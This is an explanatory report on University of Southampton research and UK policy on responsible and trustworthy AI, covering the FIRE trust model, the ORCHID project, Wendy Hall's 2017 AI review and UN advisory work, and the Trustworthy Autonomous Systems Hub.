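# The University of Southampton and UK research on responsible and trustworthy AI

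## Web science and multi-agent systems at Southampton

The University of Southampton leads Responsible AI UK (RAI UK), a £31 million national AI research programme that began in 2023. From 2020 it also led the UKRI Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub (TAS Hub), which coordinated research on machines that act with little or no direct human control. Much of this work builds on that of four computer scientists. Dame Wendy Hall directs the university's Web Science Institute. Her University of Southampton profile lists her as co-chair of the UK government's 2017 AI review and, from 2023, a member of the United Nations advisory body on AI. Nick Jennings built up the study of software agents at Southampton from 1999 until he left in 2016. Sir Nigel Shadbolt worked with both Hall and Jennings and later became principal of Jesus College, Oxford. Gopal Ramchurn, who leads RAI UK, was already writing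 with Jennings about trust between agents in 2003.

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) is the public body that distributes most government research funding, and the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) is the part of it that covers computing. Responsible AI means the study and practice of building and using AI with regard to its effects on people, their rights and society, as well as its technical performance. Trust is a person's or agent's willingness to rely on a system, while trustworthiness is whether the system deserves it. A driver who lets go of the wheel in a car that cannot steer itself in heavy rain trusts an untrustworthy system, while hospital doctors who ignore an accurate diagnostic program fail to trust one that deserves it. A publicity campaign to increase trust might help in the hospital, but it would make the driver's problem worse.

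### Web science

Web science is the study of the World Wide Web as a joint product of technology and human behaviour. Leslie Carr, a professor of web science at Southampton, traces the field to conversations in 2004 with Tim Berners-Lee, the Web's inventor. In a University of Southampton brochure, Carr recalls that most universities then treated the Web as one more branch of internet computing, which did not need a discipline of its own. The Southampton group thought the Web would have much larger effects. Berners-Lee, Hall and Shadbolt were among the founders of the Web Science Research Initiative, a joint venture with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The initiative is usually dated to 2006, though the university's brochure gives 2007.

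The founders claimed that nobody can understand the Web from its engineering alone. The technical standards specify how one page links to another, but not what people will do with links. Once search engines began to treat a link as a vote for a page, people began to manufacture links, and the engines had to change again. In an interview for the Web Science Institute's *The Science of the Socio-Technical* (2024), Carr describes the early work as a study of how the Web was changing the world and how the world was "pushing back". Carr concludes that people who build such systems need some knowledge of law, psychology, politics and economics as well as computing.

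It is not obvious that studying the web requires its own discipline rather than collaboration between computer scientists and sociologists, and what Southampton has built looks more like a meeting place for existing disciplines. EPSRC funded a doctoral training centre in web science in 2009, which the university describes as the world's first, and later funded a second. The Web Science Institute followed in 2014. In about 2023 it brought together 168 academics from computing, the social and natural sciences, the humanities, medicine, business and law, apparently more as a network than as a staff.

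Much of the institute's work consists of small grants that help such people start projects together. The Web Science Institute's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) describes several. One team is training wave forecasts on past readings from individual coastal buoys, so that the authorities know sooner when to close flood gates. Another is comparing machine translations of clinical trial documents with professional ones, because many trials exclude people who do not read English. The institute also supports a project to work with people who have lost a pregnancy to design a data trust, an arrangement for sharing data on agreed terms.

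Since 2024 the institute has also coordinated AI@Southampton, an initiative to connect AI researchers across the university. The initiative has appointed "AI champions" in the faculties, set up a special interest group on responsible AI and helps researchers find funding. It formally launched in 2025, at the end of a ten-day festival. Carr described the institute's role in 2024 as signposting, saying "We are not saying we're the place where the AI is happening". A related project, Civic AI, grew out of an agreement that the university signed with neighbouring councils in 2023. Local councils, businesses, schools and charities had told the university that they needed help to adopt AI safely, according to Sue Littlemore, who co-chairs the project's steering group with Hall. The Web Science Institute's description of Civic AI mentions a programme of events and workshops but does not yet include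 an example of a council service that works differently as a result.

### Agents that rate one another

Southampton's research on multi-agent systems came out of the same group as its work on the Web. A multi-agent system consists of several programs, robots or people, each with its own goals and information, that interact, cooperate or compete. Jennings started working on such systems in 1988 and told Archives of IT in a 2020 interview that they were then "a niche part of a niche area". In 1999 Jennings moved from Queen Mary, in London, to Southampton's Intelligence, Agents and Multimedia group, which Hall headed and which included Shadbolt. Jennings took over the group when Hall became head of department. As it grew, it split into two groups, one for the Web and the other for agents and complex systems.

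Trust was an early theme because when programs with different owners make contracts with one another, some will break them. Ramchurn, Sierra and colleagues (2003) offered one way for an agent to assess past dealings before agreeing to new ones, in *A computational trust model for multi-agent interactions based on confidence and reputation*. Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt (2006) presented a fuller model, FIRE, in *An integrated trust and reputation model for open multi-agent systems*. In an open system, agents belong to different owners and come and go freely, no central authority controls them, and none of them can see the whole system.

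The paper defines trust as agent *a*'s subjective probability that agent *b* will perform some action, judged before *a* can check and in a situation where the outcome affects what *a* does. This definition is narrower than willingness to rely, but it serves the same purpose, since an agent estimates how trustworthy each possible partner is and relies on the one it rates highest.

FIRE draws on four kinds of evidence. Interaction trust comes from the agent's own past dealings with the partner. Role-based trust comes from rules that the agent's owner writes in advance, for instance that a program belonging to the same company will be honest. For witness reputation, the agent asks its acquaintances for their ratings of the partner, and those who have none pass the request on to others who might. For certified reputation, the partner collects signed ratings from those it has served and hands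 them over on request, like references in a job application. The partner will hand over only its best ratings, but a newcomer with no history and no acquaintances can still use them, which was the paper's main novelty.

A rating is a number *v* from −1 (entirely bad) to +1 (entirely good) for one aspect of one transaction, such as the quality of a news item. Each kind of evidence yields a set of ratings, or of rules in the same form, and FIRE takes their weighted mean:

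T = (ω₁v₁ + ω₂v₂ + … + ωₙvₙ) / (ω₁ + ω₂ + … + ωₙ)

For an agent's own experience the weight depends on age alone, ω = e^(−Δt/λ), where Δt is the time since the rating and λ is a constant that the designer picks. To make a rating lose half its weight in five time steps, the designer sets λ = 5/ln 2, or about 7.2. Suppose a partner earned −0.4 five steps ago and 0.8 just now. The weights are 0.5 and 1, so

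T = (1 × 0.8 + 0.5 × (−0.4)) / (1 + 0.5) = (0.8 − 0.2) / 1.5 = 0.4

A plain average would give 0.2. The model leans towards the recent, better performance.

Two ratings are weak evidence, so FIRE also computes a reliability between 0 and 1 for each score by multiplying two numbers. The first is 1 − e^(−γΣω), which rises with the total weight of the ratings; γ is another constant to be tuned. The second is 1 minus half the ratings' weighted average distance from T, which falls as the ratings disagree. In the example, that distance is (1 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8)/1.5, or 0.53, so the second number is 0.73. If γ is ln 2, the first is 0.65, and the reliability is about 0.47. FIRE then combines the scores from its four kinds of evidence in another weighted mean, weighting each score by its reliability times a coefficient that the user sets.

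The formulas reveal a weakness in this last step. References that a partner has picked for being excellent will also agree with one another, and the formulas count agreement as reliability. If the partner in the example supplies references that average 0.9 with a reliability of 0.8, and the coefficients are equal, the overall score rises from 0.4 to 0.71. Huynh and colleagues were aware that references overstate a partner's performance. A user can lower the coefficient for references, but has to know to do it.

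They tested FIRE in simulation, with consumer agents choosing among good, ordinary, bad and erratic providers. With 100 providers and 500 consumers, agents that relied on their own experience needed more than 100 interactions to do reasonably well, and even then they did worse than agents using references had done after five. This large gain depends on every agent reporting honestly, an assumption the paper calls unrealistic. Huynh's doctoral thesis, *Trust and reputation in open multi-agent systems*, later added a measure of each reporter's credibility.

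A harder problem would remain even if all reports were honest, because a seller can fill ten small orders perfectly and then cheat on a large one. Before the large order, its score is exactly 1 and its ratings agree completely. The weights don't reflect how much is at stake, and a seller waiting to cheat has the same record as an honest one. Fading weights help an agent react after the fraud, but they also help the seller recover. Ten steps later, the −1 has a quarter of its original weight, and combined with a single new +1 it gives a score of 0.6. The score also covers only what the partner did for whoever rated it, so it leaves out harm to third parties, which is a large part of what responsible AI is about.

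### ORCHID and human-agent collectives

In FIRE every participant is a piece of software. Jennings told Archives of IT that this became an obstacle when the group tried to put its systems to use, because people "didn't want to deploy them in a completely autonomous fashion" and wanted humans involved in the decisions. ORCHID, which Jennings led from January 2011 to the end of 2015, was his first project to give humans that role. It cost £10 million, half from EPSRC and half in matched support from partners such as the defence company BAE Systems, and involved about 60 researchers at Southampton, Oxford and Nottingham, according to a university press release, *ORCHID project re-inventing our relationship with computers* (2015).

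*On Human-Agent Collectives*, by Jennings, Moreau and colleagues, is the programme's central statement. Communications of the ACM published it in December 2014 as *Human-agent collectives*. A human-agent collective is a team of people and software that forms for a task and then disbands, with control passing back and forth between them. In the paper's example, set in the aftermath of a disaster, rescuers register in the morning what they can and want to do. A person or a program drafts a plan, the rescuers amend it, and the software replans around their changes. Drones survey an area and interrupt people only when they get into difficulty or find something important enough. Later in the day, a coordinator may overrule the software because its estimate of how tired people are is wrong.

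Four research problems follow from this picture. "Flexible autonomy" is deciding who should be in control at each moment. "Agile teaming" is forming and dissolving teams quickly. Existing methods coped with tens of members, but a real disaster involves hundreds or thousands. "Incentive engineering" is getting people to take part and do the useful jobs. The paper describes a payment scheme that won a contest to find red balloons by rewarding people for recruiting their friends as well as for finding balloons. But essentially the same scheme attracted very few volunteers when another project used it in a campaign to help heart attack patients. The fourth problem is building an "accountable information infrastructure", a record of where each piece of data came from, who or what handled it, and how.

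That record is the biggest departure from FIRE, because a person can use it to trace why a decision was made, whereas an agent uses a score to decide whom to choose. Jennings and colleagues acknowledged that the link from such records to trust was still "folklore", with no principled method that suited these collectives. They also raised, but did not answer, the questions of who is responsible when a collective gets something wrong and whether people would accept software that makes mistakes while it learns a job.

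*A disaster response system based on human-agent collectives* (Ramchurn, Huynh and colleagues, 2016) describes the most complete system ORCHID built, a prototype that combined drone coordination, reports from the public, a planning tool for rescuers and a tool for tracking where information came from. Sampson's article for engineers, *Research to redefine human machine relationship*, reported that one operator could control up to six drones and that the project had produced eight patents. In 2015, the Dutch firm Quby acquired Joulo, a spin-out company that advised households on heating.

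ORCHID's clearest effect on public practice was in Hampshire, where emergency planners used its software to rethink the evacuation of the area around the Fawley oil refinery. They raised their estimate for clearing Fawley village from an educated guess of one hour to three hours, and changed their procedures and their plans for congestion. This comes from the project team's own entry in the funder's database, UKRI's *Human-Agent Collectives*, but the claim names an authority and includes a number. The evidence for the better-known story is weaker. After the 2015 Nepal earthquake, the charity Rescue Global used ORCHID's methods alongside its own manual ones to decide where to send water filters. Jennings recalls that the software found several of the same places faster, plus some others that proved to be good choices, but the account omits how many places there were and how many of the software's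 suggestions were bad.

### Jennings as a government adviser

For most of the time ORCHID ran, Jennings also worked for the government as its first Chief Scientific Adviser for National Security. The government's biography, *Professor Nick Jennings*, dates the post from 2010 to 2015. Academia Europaea's *Nicholas R. Jennings* gives 2016 as the final year, but 2015 is more likely because CogX's *Anthony Finkelstein* dates the successor's appointment to December 2015.

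In the Archives of IT interview, Jennings says that good science was going on in national security without a senior person to lead it, and that, as the new adviser, Jennings set up a scientific function to prepare for the longer term. Jennings mentions cybersecurity, data analysis, home-made explosives and the behaviour of terrorists, but not trust in AI. Jennings also says it took a while to learn how to be effective among officials for whom science was only one consideration.

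It is hard to tell from outside how much difference this made. The government's page *Chief Scientific Adviser for National Security* records that Danielle George took up the post in April 2025. Successive governments evidently thought it worth keeping, which is some evidence that its first holder set it up well. Jennings was made a Companion of the Order of the Bath in 2016, partly for services to national security science. None of these accounts links a specific decision to Jennings's advice, though in this field any such link might well stay secret. The 2020 biography lists no later government post.

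In 2014 Jennings became Southampton's Regius Professor of Computer Science, a title granted by the monarch. He left in 2016 to become vice-provost for research and enterprise at Imperial College London. Ramchurn, who co-wrote the 2014 paper on collectives, remained at Southampton.

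## Wendy Hall's policy work: the 2017 AI review and the UN advisory body

Most of Hall's advice to the government is public, whereas little of Jennings's is, so readers can compare her recommendations with what governments then did. In 2017 she and Jérôme Pesenti, chief executive of the AI company BenevolentTech, reviewed the UK's AI industry for Theresa May's government. In 2023 and 2024 she was one of 39 members of a United Nations body that proposed how countries might govern AI together.

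### The review and its £630 billion

Ministers announced the review in March 2017 and published it that October as Hall and Pesenti's *Growing the artificial intelligence industry in the UK* (2017). They had asked how AI could "best thrive and grow" in the country, to inform policy in the business and culture departments. Their press release, *Industry-led review details plans to supercharge UK Artificial Intelligence (AI) industry* (2017), opened with the prospect of an extra £630 billion for the economy.

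That figure was probably not Hall and Pesenti's own. Digital Watch's *Report outlines recommendations for UK to advance in AI* gives it as $814 billion by 2035, with annual growth rising from 2.5% to 3.9%. Tech Monitor reported the same numbers from a study by Frontier Economics and the consultancy Accenture, so that study is almost certainly the source. The study was very optimistic. It predicted that AI would double growth across 12 developed economies and raise labour productivity by about 40%, and Accenture sells the kind of advice that companies would want if this were true. By 2019 the government was quoting £232 billion by 2030 instead. Neither forecast shows how much any particular recommendation would add to the economy, because both cover AI as a whole.

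The UK government's *Recommendations of the review* (2017) lists 18 recommendations in four groups. The three on data were to develop data trusts, to publish the data behind publicly funded research, and to let people with the right to read published research also mine it with software. Six concerned skills: industry-funded master's degrees, conversion degrees for graduates of other subjects, doctoral places, online courses, fellowships and a more diverse workforce. For research, Hall and Pesenti wanted the Alan Turing Institute to become the national institute for AI, universities to simplify how they license inventions, and public bodies to coordinate their demand for computing. The last six, on uptake, included an AI Council, a framework for explaining AI decisions, more help for AI exporters, and guidance for companies and the public sector.

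Hall then worked with the business secretary, Greg Clark, while the government incorporated the review into its industrial strategy. This led to the AI Sector Deal of April 2018. In *AI- how we got here*, Hall (2025) recalls a billion-dollar government investment, but the UK government's *AI Sector Deal One Year On* (2019) puts the package at £1 billion from government and industry together. Ministers had already named AI as a major opportunity in January 2017, before they announced the review, so they would probably have spent some money on AI without it, and its influence is easier to see in what they chose to fund.

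### Data trusts

Hall and Pesenti described data trusts as "proven and trusted frameworks and agreements" for exchanging data securely and to mutual benefit. For example, if a company needed a hospital's scans to train a diagnostic program, a standard framework would save them from negotiating from scratch who may see what. The word "proven" was optimistic, because the review recommended developing such frameworks. Kieron O'Hara, a colleague of Hall's at Southampton, noted in a passage reproduced on The Living Library that the review left the structure of data trusts open.

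The Open Data Institute soon filled the gap with a definition, which it used as the title of *A data trust provides independent, fiduciary stewardship of data*. "Fiduciary" means that the steward has a legal duty to act in other people's interests, as the trustees of a pension fund do. According to the PHG Foundation's *Are data trusts trustworthy?*, the institute also requires a clear purpose, a defined way of making decisions, a description of how the benefits are shared, and sustainable funding. A contract between the hospital and the company could satisfy the review's wording but not this definition, since neither party is independent. UK Biobank meets the definition because it is a charitable company whose trustees have looked after genetic data and samples from half a million people since 2006, well before the review recommended data trusts to the government.

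In *Data Trusts*, a Web Science Institute paper, O'Hara (2019) was stricter than the review in another way. For O'Hara, a data trust operates under existing law and helps organisations to handle data in a trustworthy way through its ethical rules, technical design and management. It cannot make an illegal use of data legal, and it will usually add duties beyond those in law. Organisations would accept these duties because others will share more data with organisations they consider trustworthy.

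This is a sensible bargain if outsiders can tell which data trusts deserve their trust. The PHG Foundation found little oversight of that, and the Open Data Institute warned in *Defining a data trust* that companies might use data trusts to hide profits or escape data protection duties, much as people have used ordinary trusts to avoid tax. By 2020 people also disagreed about whom data trusts were for. The Open Data Institute's *Data trusts in 2020* describes work by Anouk Ruhaak, a fellow at the Mozilla Foundation, on arrangements in which many individuals hand their data or data rights to a trustee, which is very different from two organisations agreeing to exchange data.

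The government funded three pilots with the Open Data Institute, on the illegal wildlife trade, food waste, and public services in the London borough of Greenwich. They reported in April 2019 and found "huge demand" for data trusts and similar models, along with potential benefits such as lower costs and a fairer say over how data is used. But the pilots covered only scoping and design, the first stages of setting up a data trust. They could show that organisations liked the idea, but they provided little evidence on whether a working data trust would deliver these benefits. The government said algorithms trained on shared wildlife images "could help" border officers recognise illegal animal products, but it did not give their accuracy or name a border post that used them.

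The AI Council and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research charity, returned to data trusts in *Legal mechanisms for data stewardship* (2021). By then data trusts were one of three options, alongside cooperatives and arrangements based on company or contract law. Hall and Pesenti's recommendation started a serious debate about how to look after data, but it did not produce the tested, reusable framework they had asked for. At Southampton, the Web Science Institute is still working on the idea in its project with people who have lost a pregnancy.

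### The right to mine

Text and data mining means using software to find patterns in large collections of text or data. It usually involves copying the works, so copyright applies. Since 2014 UK law has let researchers make such copies for non-commercial research if they have lawful access to the material, and publishers cannot use contracts to stop them, as the Intellectual Property Office's *Exceptions to copyright* (2014) explains. Hall and Pesenti wanted to go further for published research, so that "the right to read is also the right to mine data", provided the mining did not result in products that substitute for the original works.

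In June 2022 the government announced a much broader exception that would cover commercial mining and not be limited to research papers, according to Linklaters' *UK Government announces new copyright exception for commercial text and data mining*. In January 2023 the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee urged an immediate pause, and on 1 February the science minister, George Freeman, told the Commons that the plan would not go ahead, according to Mondaq's *UK withdraws plans for broader text and data mining*. A later government proposed another broad exception, from which copyright owners could opt out. Its consultation drew 11,520 responses, and most respondents rejected the idea. In its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in March, the government dropped the opt-out as its preferred option and said it would not change the law until it was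 confident of the effects.

The 2014 exception therefore still stands, and nobody has enacted the review's version. In October 2026 Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons culture and media committee, had to ask in a letter, *AI and copyright* (2026), which minister was now responsible. The courts may settle part of the question first. Getty Images, a picture agency, lost a copyright claim against the AI company Stability AI in the High Court in 2025 and took it to the Court of Appeal in November 2026. Pinsent Masons cautions in *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* that the appeal will leave some questions open.

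Unfortunately, the later plans omitted the review's condition about substitutes. Artists and publishers object mainly that AI systems learn from their work and then compete with it. A narrower exception for research papers might have met less resistance, although it would have been hard to decide when a chatbot's answer substitutes for a paper.

### Places, guidance and the AI Council

The recommendations on training were the most successful. Hall and Pesenti had asked for at least 200 extra doctoral places, growing each year, and for industry to sponsor an initial 300 master's students. In February 2019 the government announced 16 doctoral training centres, which were to produce 1,000 PhDs over five years, an average of 200 a year. It also announced a first wave of industry-funded master's places, without giving a number, and in June it added 2,500 places on conversion courses, with up to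 1,000 scholarships. These figures are for places promised, not degrees completed, and they come from a progress report that the government has since withdrawn. But the policy lasted, and Hall told the Lords in October 2023 that public funding for doctoral centres in AI continued the strategy and had been "really good".

Hall and Pesenti made 18 recommendations. The one closest to responsible AI was that the Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates the use of personal data, and the Alan Turing Institute should develop a framework for explaining decisions made by AI. The two bodies published joint guidance, *Explaining decisions made with AI*, in 2020. A bank could use it to decide what to tell someone whose loan application an AI system has rejected. The guidance is not a statutory code, so ignoring it is not in itself illegal.

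The AI Council began work in 2019 under Tabitha Goldstaub, an entrepreneur, with Hall as "skills champion" and Jennings among its members. It advised on the National AI Strategy of 2021 and the white paper on AI regulation of March 2023. It met for the last time on 21 June 2023, according to the UK government's *AI Council* page. The government said in a news story, also called *AI Council* (2023), that members' terms were ending and that a wider group of expert advisers would replace them. Members could serve for up to three years, so their terms were indeed ending, but the government could have appointed new members if it had wanted to keep the council.

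Hall was plainly unhappy about it. Four months later, in the Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), she said she had heard nothing more about the group of advisers and did not know whether she was still skills champion. She wanted a new council to "hold the Government's feet to the fire". She thought a pool of experts was a reasonable model, but that ministers would do better with a fixed group they got to know over several years. She acknowledged her own interest in this ("I would say that, of course"). She also said that the council had written to a minister about large language models before ChatGPT made them famous. The letter is private, so outsiders cannot judge how good the warning was.

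The Office for AI, which the government set up to deliver the Sector Deal, no longer exists either. The science department absorbed it into a policy directorate, and in 2026 the government abolished the department and split its work three ways, according to the UK government's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* page. Since July 2026 a taskforce under Lord Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser, has run AI strategy. The government's announcement, *AI to power change at the heart of government*, describes the taskforce as a unit of government answerable to the prime minister, whereas Hall had asked for independent critics.

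### Growth and ethics

The review can be criticised for treating AI as an industry to be enlarged and leaving ethics and regulation to others. Hall largely agrees about its purpose, writing in 2025 that it "was all about economic growth and job creation". None of the 18 recommendations proposes a new law or regulator, or a limit on any use of AI. Those on explanation, diversity and data trusts do bear on how AI affects people, but even data trusts were meant to get more data to developers.

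The ministers who commissioned the review had asked about growth, which explains much of this but not all of it, because independent reviewers can tell ministers that their question is too narrow. Hall says regulation began to appear in national AI strategies only around 2021, when the European Union was preparing its AI Act. That is a fair account, but facial recognition and biased algorithms were already familiar problems in 2017.

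The objection applies less to Hall's later views. In 2023 she told the Lords that ChatGPT had "sharpened the need for more regulation rather than less", and wondered whether a specialist agency should coordinate the existing regulators. She wanted the government to deal first with technologies that were already doing harm, especially facial recognition and deepfakes. She also worried that a few big companies held the data needed to train models, and that the UK might have to buy its AI from America, as it already did with cloud computing.

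She has been much more dismissive of the idea that AI might wipe out humanity. When a peer raised it, she answered that this would not happen "in our lifetimes", and in 2025 she wrote that generative AI would never go rogue, although later technology might. She offered little argument for either claim. She put some of the alarm down to marketing, and suggested that Elon Musk had called for a pause because he was starting his own AI company. That may be true of Musk, but it does not explain why Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, left Google to speak about the same danger. She was more persuasive in arguing that a government that gives all its attention to the most extreme risk may neglect laws it could pass now, as she thought the UK was doing in 2023.

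### The UN advisory body

The UN set up its High-level Advisory Body on AI in October 2023 and gave it less than a year to do its work. Hall co-chaired its working group on governance with Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In *A global voice on Artificial Intelligence*, Hall stressed that the membership was unusual because half were women and many came from countries that had no part in most discussions of AI. She thought national governments would still regulate AI, while the UN's job was to coordinate principles, standards and cooperation. She compared AI to climate change because both required the whole world to take part.

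The body published an interim report for consultation, then the final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024. It made seven proposals: an international scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue between governments, an exchange for technical standards, a network to build skills, a global fund, a framework for sharing data, and a small AI office within the UN. The fund and the network were mainly for poorer countries. The proposals were the work of 39 people, and nothing in the public record shows which proposals began with Hall.

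The two proposals that have advanced furthest are the scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The UN General Assembly agreed terms for both in August 2025, and appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 over the objections of the United States. The first dialogue is scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. Hall has described the panel as a step towards unified standards and policies, "similar to historical nuclear treaties". That description is too generous, because the panel assesses existing research and reports on it each year but cannot inspect laboratories or impose requirements on companies, and military AI is outside its scope.

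### Four internets and five strategies

Hall's work for the UN draws on her view of the internet, where she thinks governance went wrong. She wrote that "bad things have happened in the name of openness" and that too many people were left out. She and O'Hara had been developing a theory of this for some years. In *Four internets*, O'Hara and Hall (2018) argued that the internet was no longer governed by a single idea, and that states such as Russia, Iran and North Korea were exploiting its openness for hacking and misinformation. A book followed in 2021. In *Five AIMS*, Hall, O'Hara and Noro (2025) applied the scheme to AI; "AIMS" stands for artificial intelligence management strategies. O'Hara and Hall summarised this work in the Atlantic Council's *Five AI management strategies*.

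| Type | On the internet | In AI |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Free flow of information; nobody needs permission to join | Shared innovation for the public good |
| Bourgeois | Regulation protects rights and civility | Development goes ahead only if rights are secure |
| Paternal | The authorities prohibit certain outcomes, such as pornography | Limits on what applications may do |
| Commercial | Property rights and markets solve shared problems | Markets and investors decide what to build |
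| Hacking | A spoiler that lives off the other four | Use of software to challenge authority |

A shop might want to recognise known thieves by their faces. A bourgeois strategy would require the developer to respect privacy and test for bias while building the system. A paternal one might ban facial recognition in shops, and a commercial one would leave the matter to the shop and its customers. Governments mix these strategies, and O'Hara and Hall advise them to be clear about which they are using and why. The two also ask whether AI is the cause of a given harm. Fake news existed before AI, so a rule aimed only at AI will not get rid of it.

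The four internets scheme is useful for sorting out arguments about regulation, and others have taken it up, including the Tony Blair Institute in a report on how the internet might break apart. Some of the accompanying judgements have dated badly, particularly the statement that generative AI "has yet to deliver".

A more serious weakness in the comparison with the internet is that AI developers have less reason to cooperate. The early internet spread across many universities, companies and countries, which all had to use common protocols to stay connected. A company with a powerful AI model does not need its rivals' models to work with its own. AI development is also far more concentrated. The United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union 5%, according to the Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*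 (2025). Speakers at a 2025 session, summarised in Digital Watch's *WS #187 Bridging Internet AI Governance From Theory to Practice*, doubted that the leading companies and governments had enough incentive to join multilateral arrangements. American opposition to the UN panel suggests that their doubts were justified.

Hall knows about the concentration, and told the Lords that the AI companies were on the American west coast and would look to Washington for regulation. The concentration is a small problem for the five types, which describe what rules are for. It is a much bigger problem for the hope that countries can coordinate on AI as they once did on the internet, because coordination among 190 countries achieves little if the two that matter most stay out.

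Europe has a small share of the computing power, but it could still influence AI through its market. *The politics and ideology of the EU AI act* (O'Hara and Hall, 2026) considers whether the Act will have a "Brussels effect", in which companies elsewhere follow European rules because they want to sell in Europe. Europe's data protection law spread partly in this way. The same could happen with AI, provided that companies would rather comply than keep their best models out of the European market.

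## The Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub, 2020 to 2024

A law like the EU's AI Act can require a system to be safe, but someone still has to work out what "safe" means for a particular car or drone and how to check it. In 2020 UKRI began a £33 million programme to study this problem in autonomous systems. Ramchurn directed the programme's central hub, which Southampton ran with King's College London and the University of Nottingham.

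### A hub and six nodes

The hub's own budget was £12 million, according to the University of Southampton's *Southampton based hub to lead UK research on Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* (2020). It paid for research, training and public engagement, with more than 60 partners including the BBC, Microsoft Research and BAE Systems. Most of the remaining money went to "nodes", single-theme research projects led from other universities.

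There were six nodes, although some accounts give seven. In June 2020 the University of Southampton (2020) expected seven, including one on responsibility, but UKRI's *New trustworthy autonomous systems projects launched* lists only six. Early the next year UKRI (2021) offered £3 million for up to four smaller projects on responsibility, probably in place of a responsibility node. Edinburgh won over £559,000 for one of them, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Project to build trust in autonomous machines* (2021). National Technology News' *Universities get £3m to bring trust to autonomous systems* puts the trust node's grant at £3 million. If the other five nodes received about the same, then the hub, the nodes and the responsibility projects account for the whole £33 million.

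Researchers from across the programme met in September 2021 to discuss what they would need to know before they could call a machine trustworthy. *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues, 2022) reports the results. The table pairs each node with the question from its area.

| Node | Lead university | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Resilience | York | How can designers describe human behaviour well enough for a machine to cooperate with people? |
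| Trust | Heriot-Watt | How can a robot's model of its user keep up as the user changes? |
| Functionality | Bristol | What standards suit a machine whose functions change while it is in use? |
| Verifiability | Leicester | How can designers write requirements that a person or a program can check? |
| Security | Lancaster | What would make a system secure in the eyes of the public as well as engineers? |
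| Governance and regulation | Edinburgh | What is a rule really for, and can anyone check that a machine serves that purpose? |

Several of these questions fall outside engineering, so UKRI wanted lawyers and social scientists in the same projects as engineers. It argued that autonomous systems already worked in controlled conditions but could do unexpected harm among people, and that people would trust technical advances only within suitable legal and social arrangements. If a driverless van hits a cyclist, for example, engineers can reconstruct what the sensors detected, but a lawyer has to work out who is liable, and a psychologist may know why the remote supervisor looked away. The van may not have recorded the evidence a court needs if the lawyer joined only after the engineers had finished designing it.

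The programme also had a commercial motive. Horizon's *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub* gives genetically modified crops and fracking as examples of how public opinion can affect an industry, and the business minister, Nadhim Zahawi, called the programme essential for "increasing people's confidence". Increasing confidence is only worthwhile if the systems deserve it. The hub's stated aim was for systems to be both trustworthy in principle and trusted in practice, but trust is much easier to measure with a questionnaire than trustworthiness.

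### Stating in advance what a machine should do

A specification is a definitive description of a system, which developers use to build or check it. Testing, mathematical proof and monitoring all compare a system with its specification. A system can therefore pass every check and still be dangerous if its specification is incomplete.

Abeywickrama and colleagues' clearest example is the driverless car. Under the Highway Code, a driver who has just overtaken should return to the left "as soon as you can but do not cut in". A learner picks up the meaning from an instructor, but a programmer has to write a numerical rule, such as letting the car move back once it is two seconds ahead of the vehicle it has passed. At 70 miles an hour that gap is about 63 metres, which is sensible on a quiet motorway, but in heavy traffic the car might never move back.

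Under another rule, drivers must not pull out in a way that makes someone else slow down. Whether the car obeys it depends partly on the other driver, so the specification has to include assumptions about people. If the designers assume nothing, the car may wait forever, because an approaching driver could always speed up. If they assume that drivers keep a steady speed, their proof of safety no longer holds when one doesn't. The same problem arises in the much simpler case of a warehouse robot that must never hit a wall. Software that tries to build a controller from this instruction alone will report that the task is impossible, because the instruction doesn't specify that walls stay still.

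Goals such as safety and progress can also conflict. In a market square where people keep wandering across the road, the safest option for a self-driving car is to wait until the way is clear, which may take hours. A human driver would creep forward. How much risk the car should take to make progress depends on what other people will accept, and no written standard specifies this.

Existing standards mostly assume that engineers fix the requirements, build the system, test it and then release it. If a car goes on learning after release, the earlier test results no longer describe how it behaves. Abeywickrama and colleagues want checks that continue while the system is running, and standards that allow continuous certification. They also point out that the specification may have to change. For example, passengers might lose trust in a car that brakes later than they like, and its makers might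 then have to alter it even though it brakes safely.

The paper is a good list of questions but offers few answers, and it deliberately leaves the mathematical form of such specifications to later work. A year later, *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) found many drafts and proposed frameworks but only a few standards directly about autonomous systems, so manufacturers still had little to follow. TAS-S (2024), the final report of the programme's security node, records that ISO 39003, an international standard on ethics for automated vehicles, incorporated the node's advice.

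### People supervising drones

While specifications are incomplete, someone has to watch the machine and step in. Southampton had studied this in its work on human-agent collectives, and the hub funded more research on it. Abioye, Naiseh and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Data Visualisation Quality and Task Density on Human-Swarm Interaction*, recruited 120 people online to search a simulated Southampton park for casualties. Drones sent back low-resolution pictures, and participants decided whether each one showed a person or a decoy, such as a tree or an animal. One group could also send a drone back for a sharper picture, though this caused a delay. Everyone did two eight-minute rounds and filled in questionnaires about trust and workload after each.

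The people who could ask for sharper pictures trusted the drones more, by a little over a quarter of a standard deviation, and reported a heavier workload. They classified 87% of their pictures correctly, against 73% in the other group. They did not find significantly more casualties, probably because the delays let them check fewer pictures. The paper concludes that the two groups performed about equally, but it reaches this conclusion by counting speed twice as heavily as accuracy, which seems wrong for a rescue. The group without sharper pictures dismissed 83 real casualties as false alarms, and the other group dismissed 49.

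This is weak evidence about trust in autonomous machines. The pictures came from a database and the drones did not interpret them, so participants were mostly rating how useful the pictures were.

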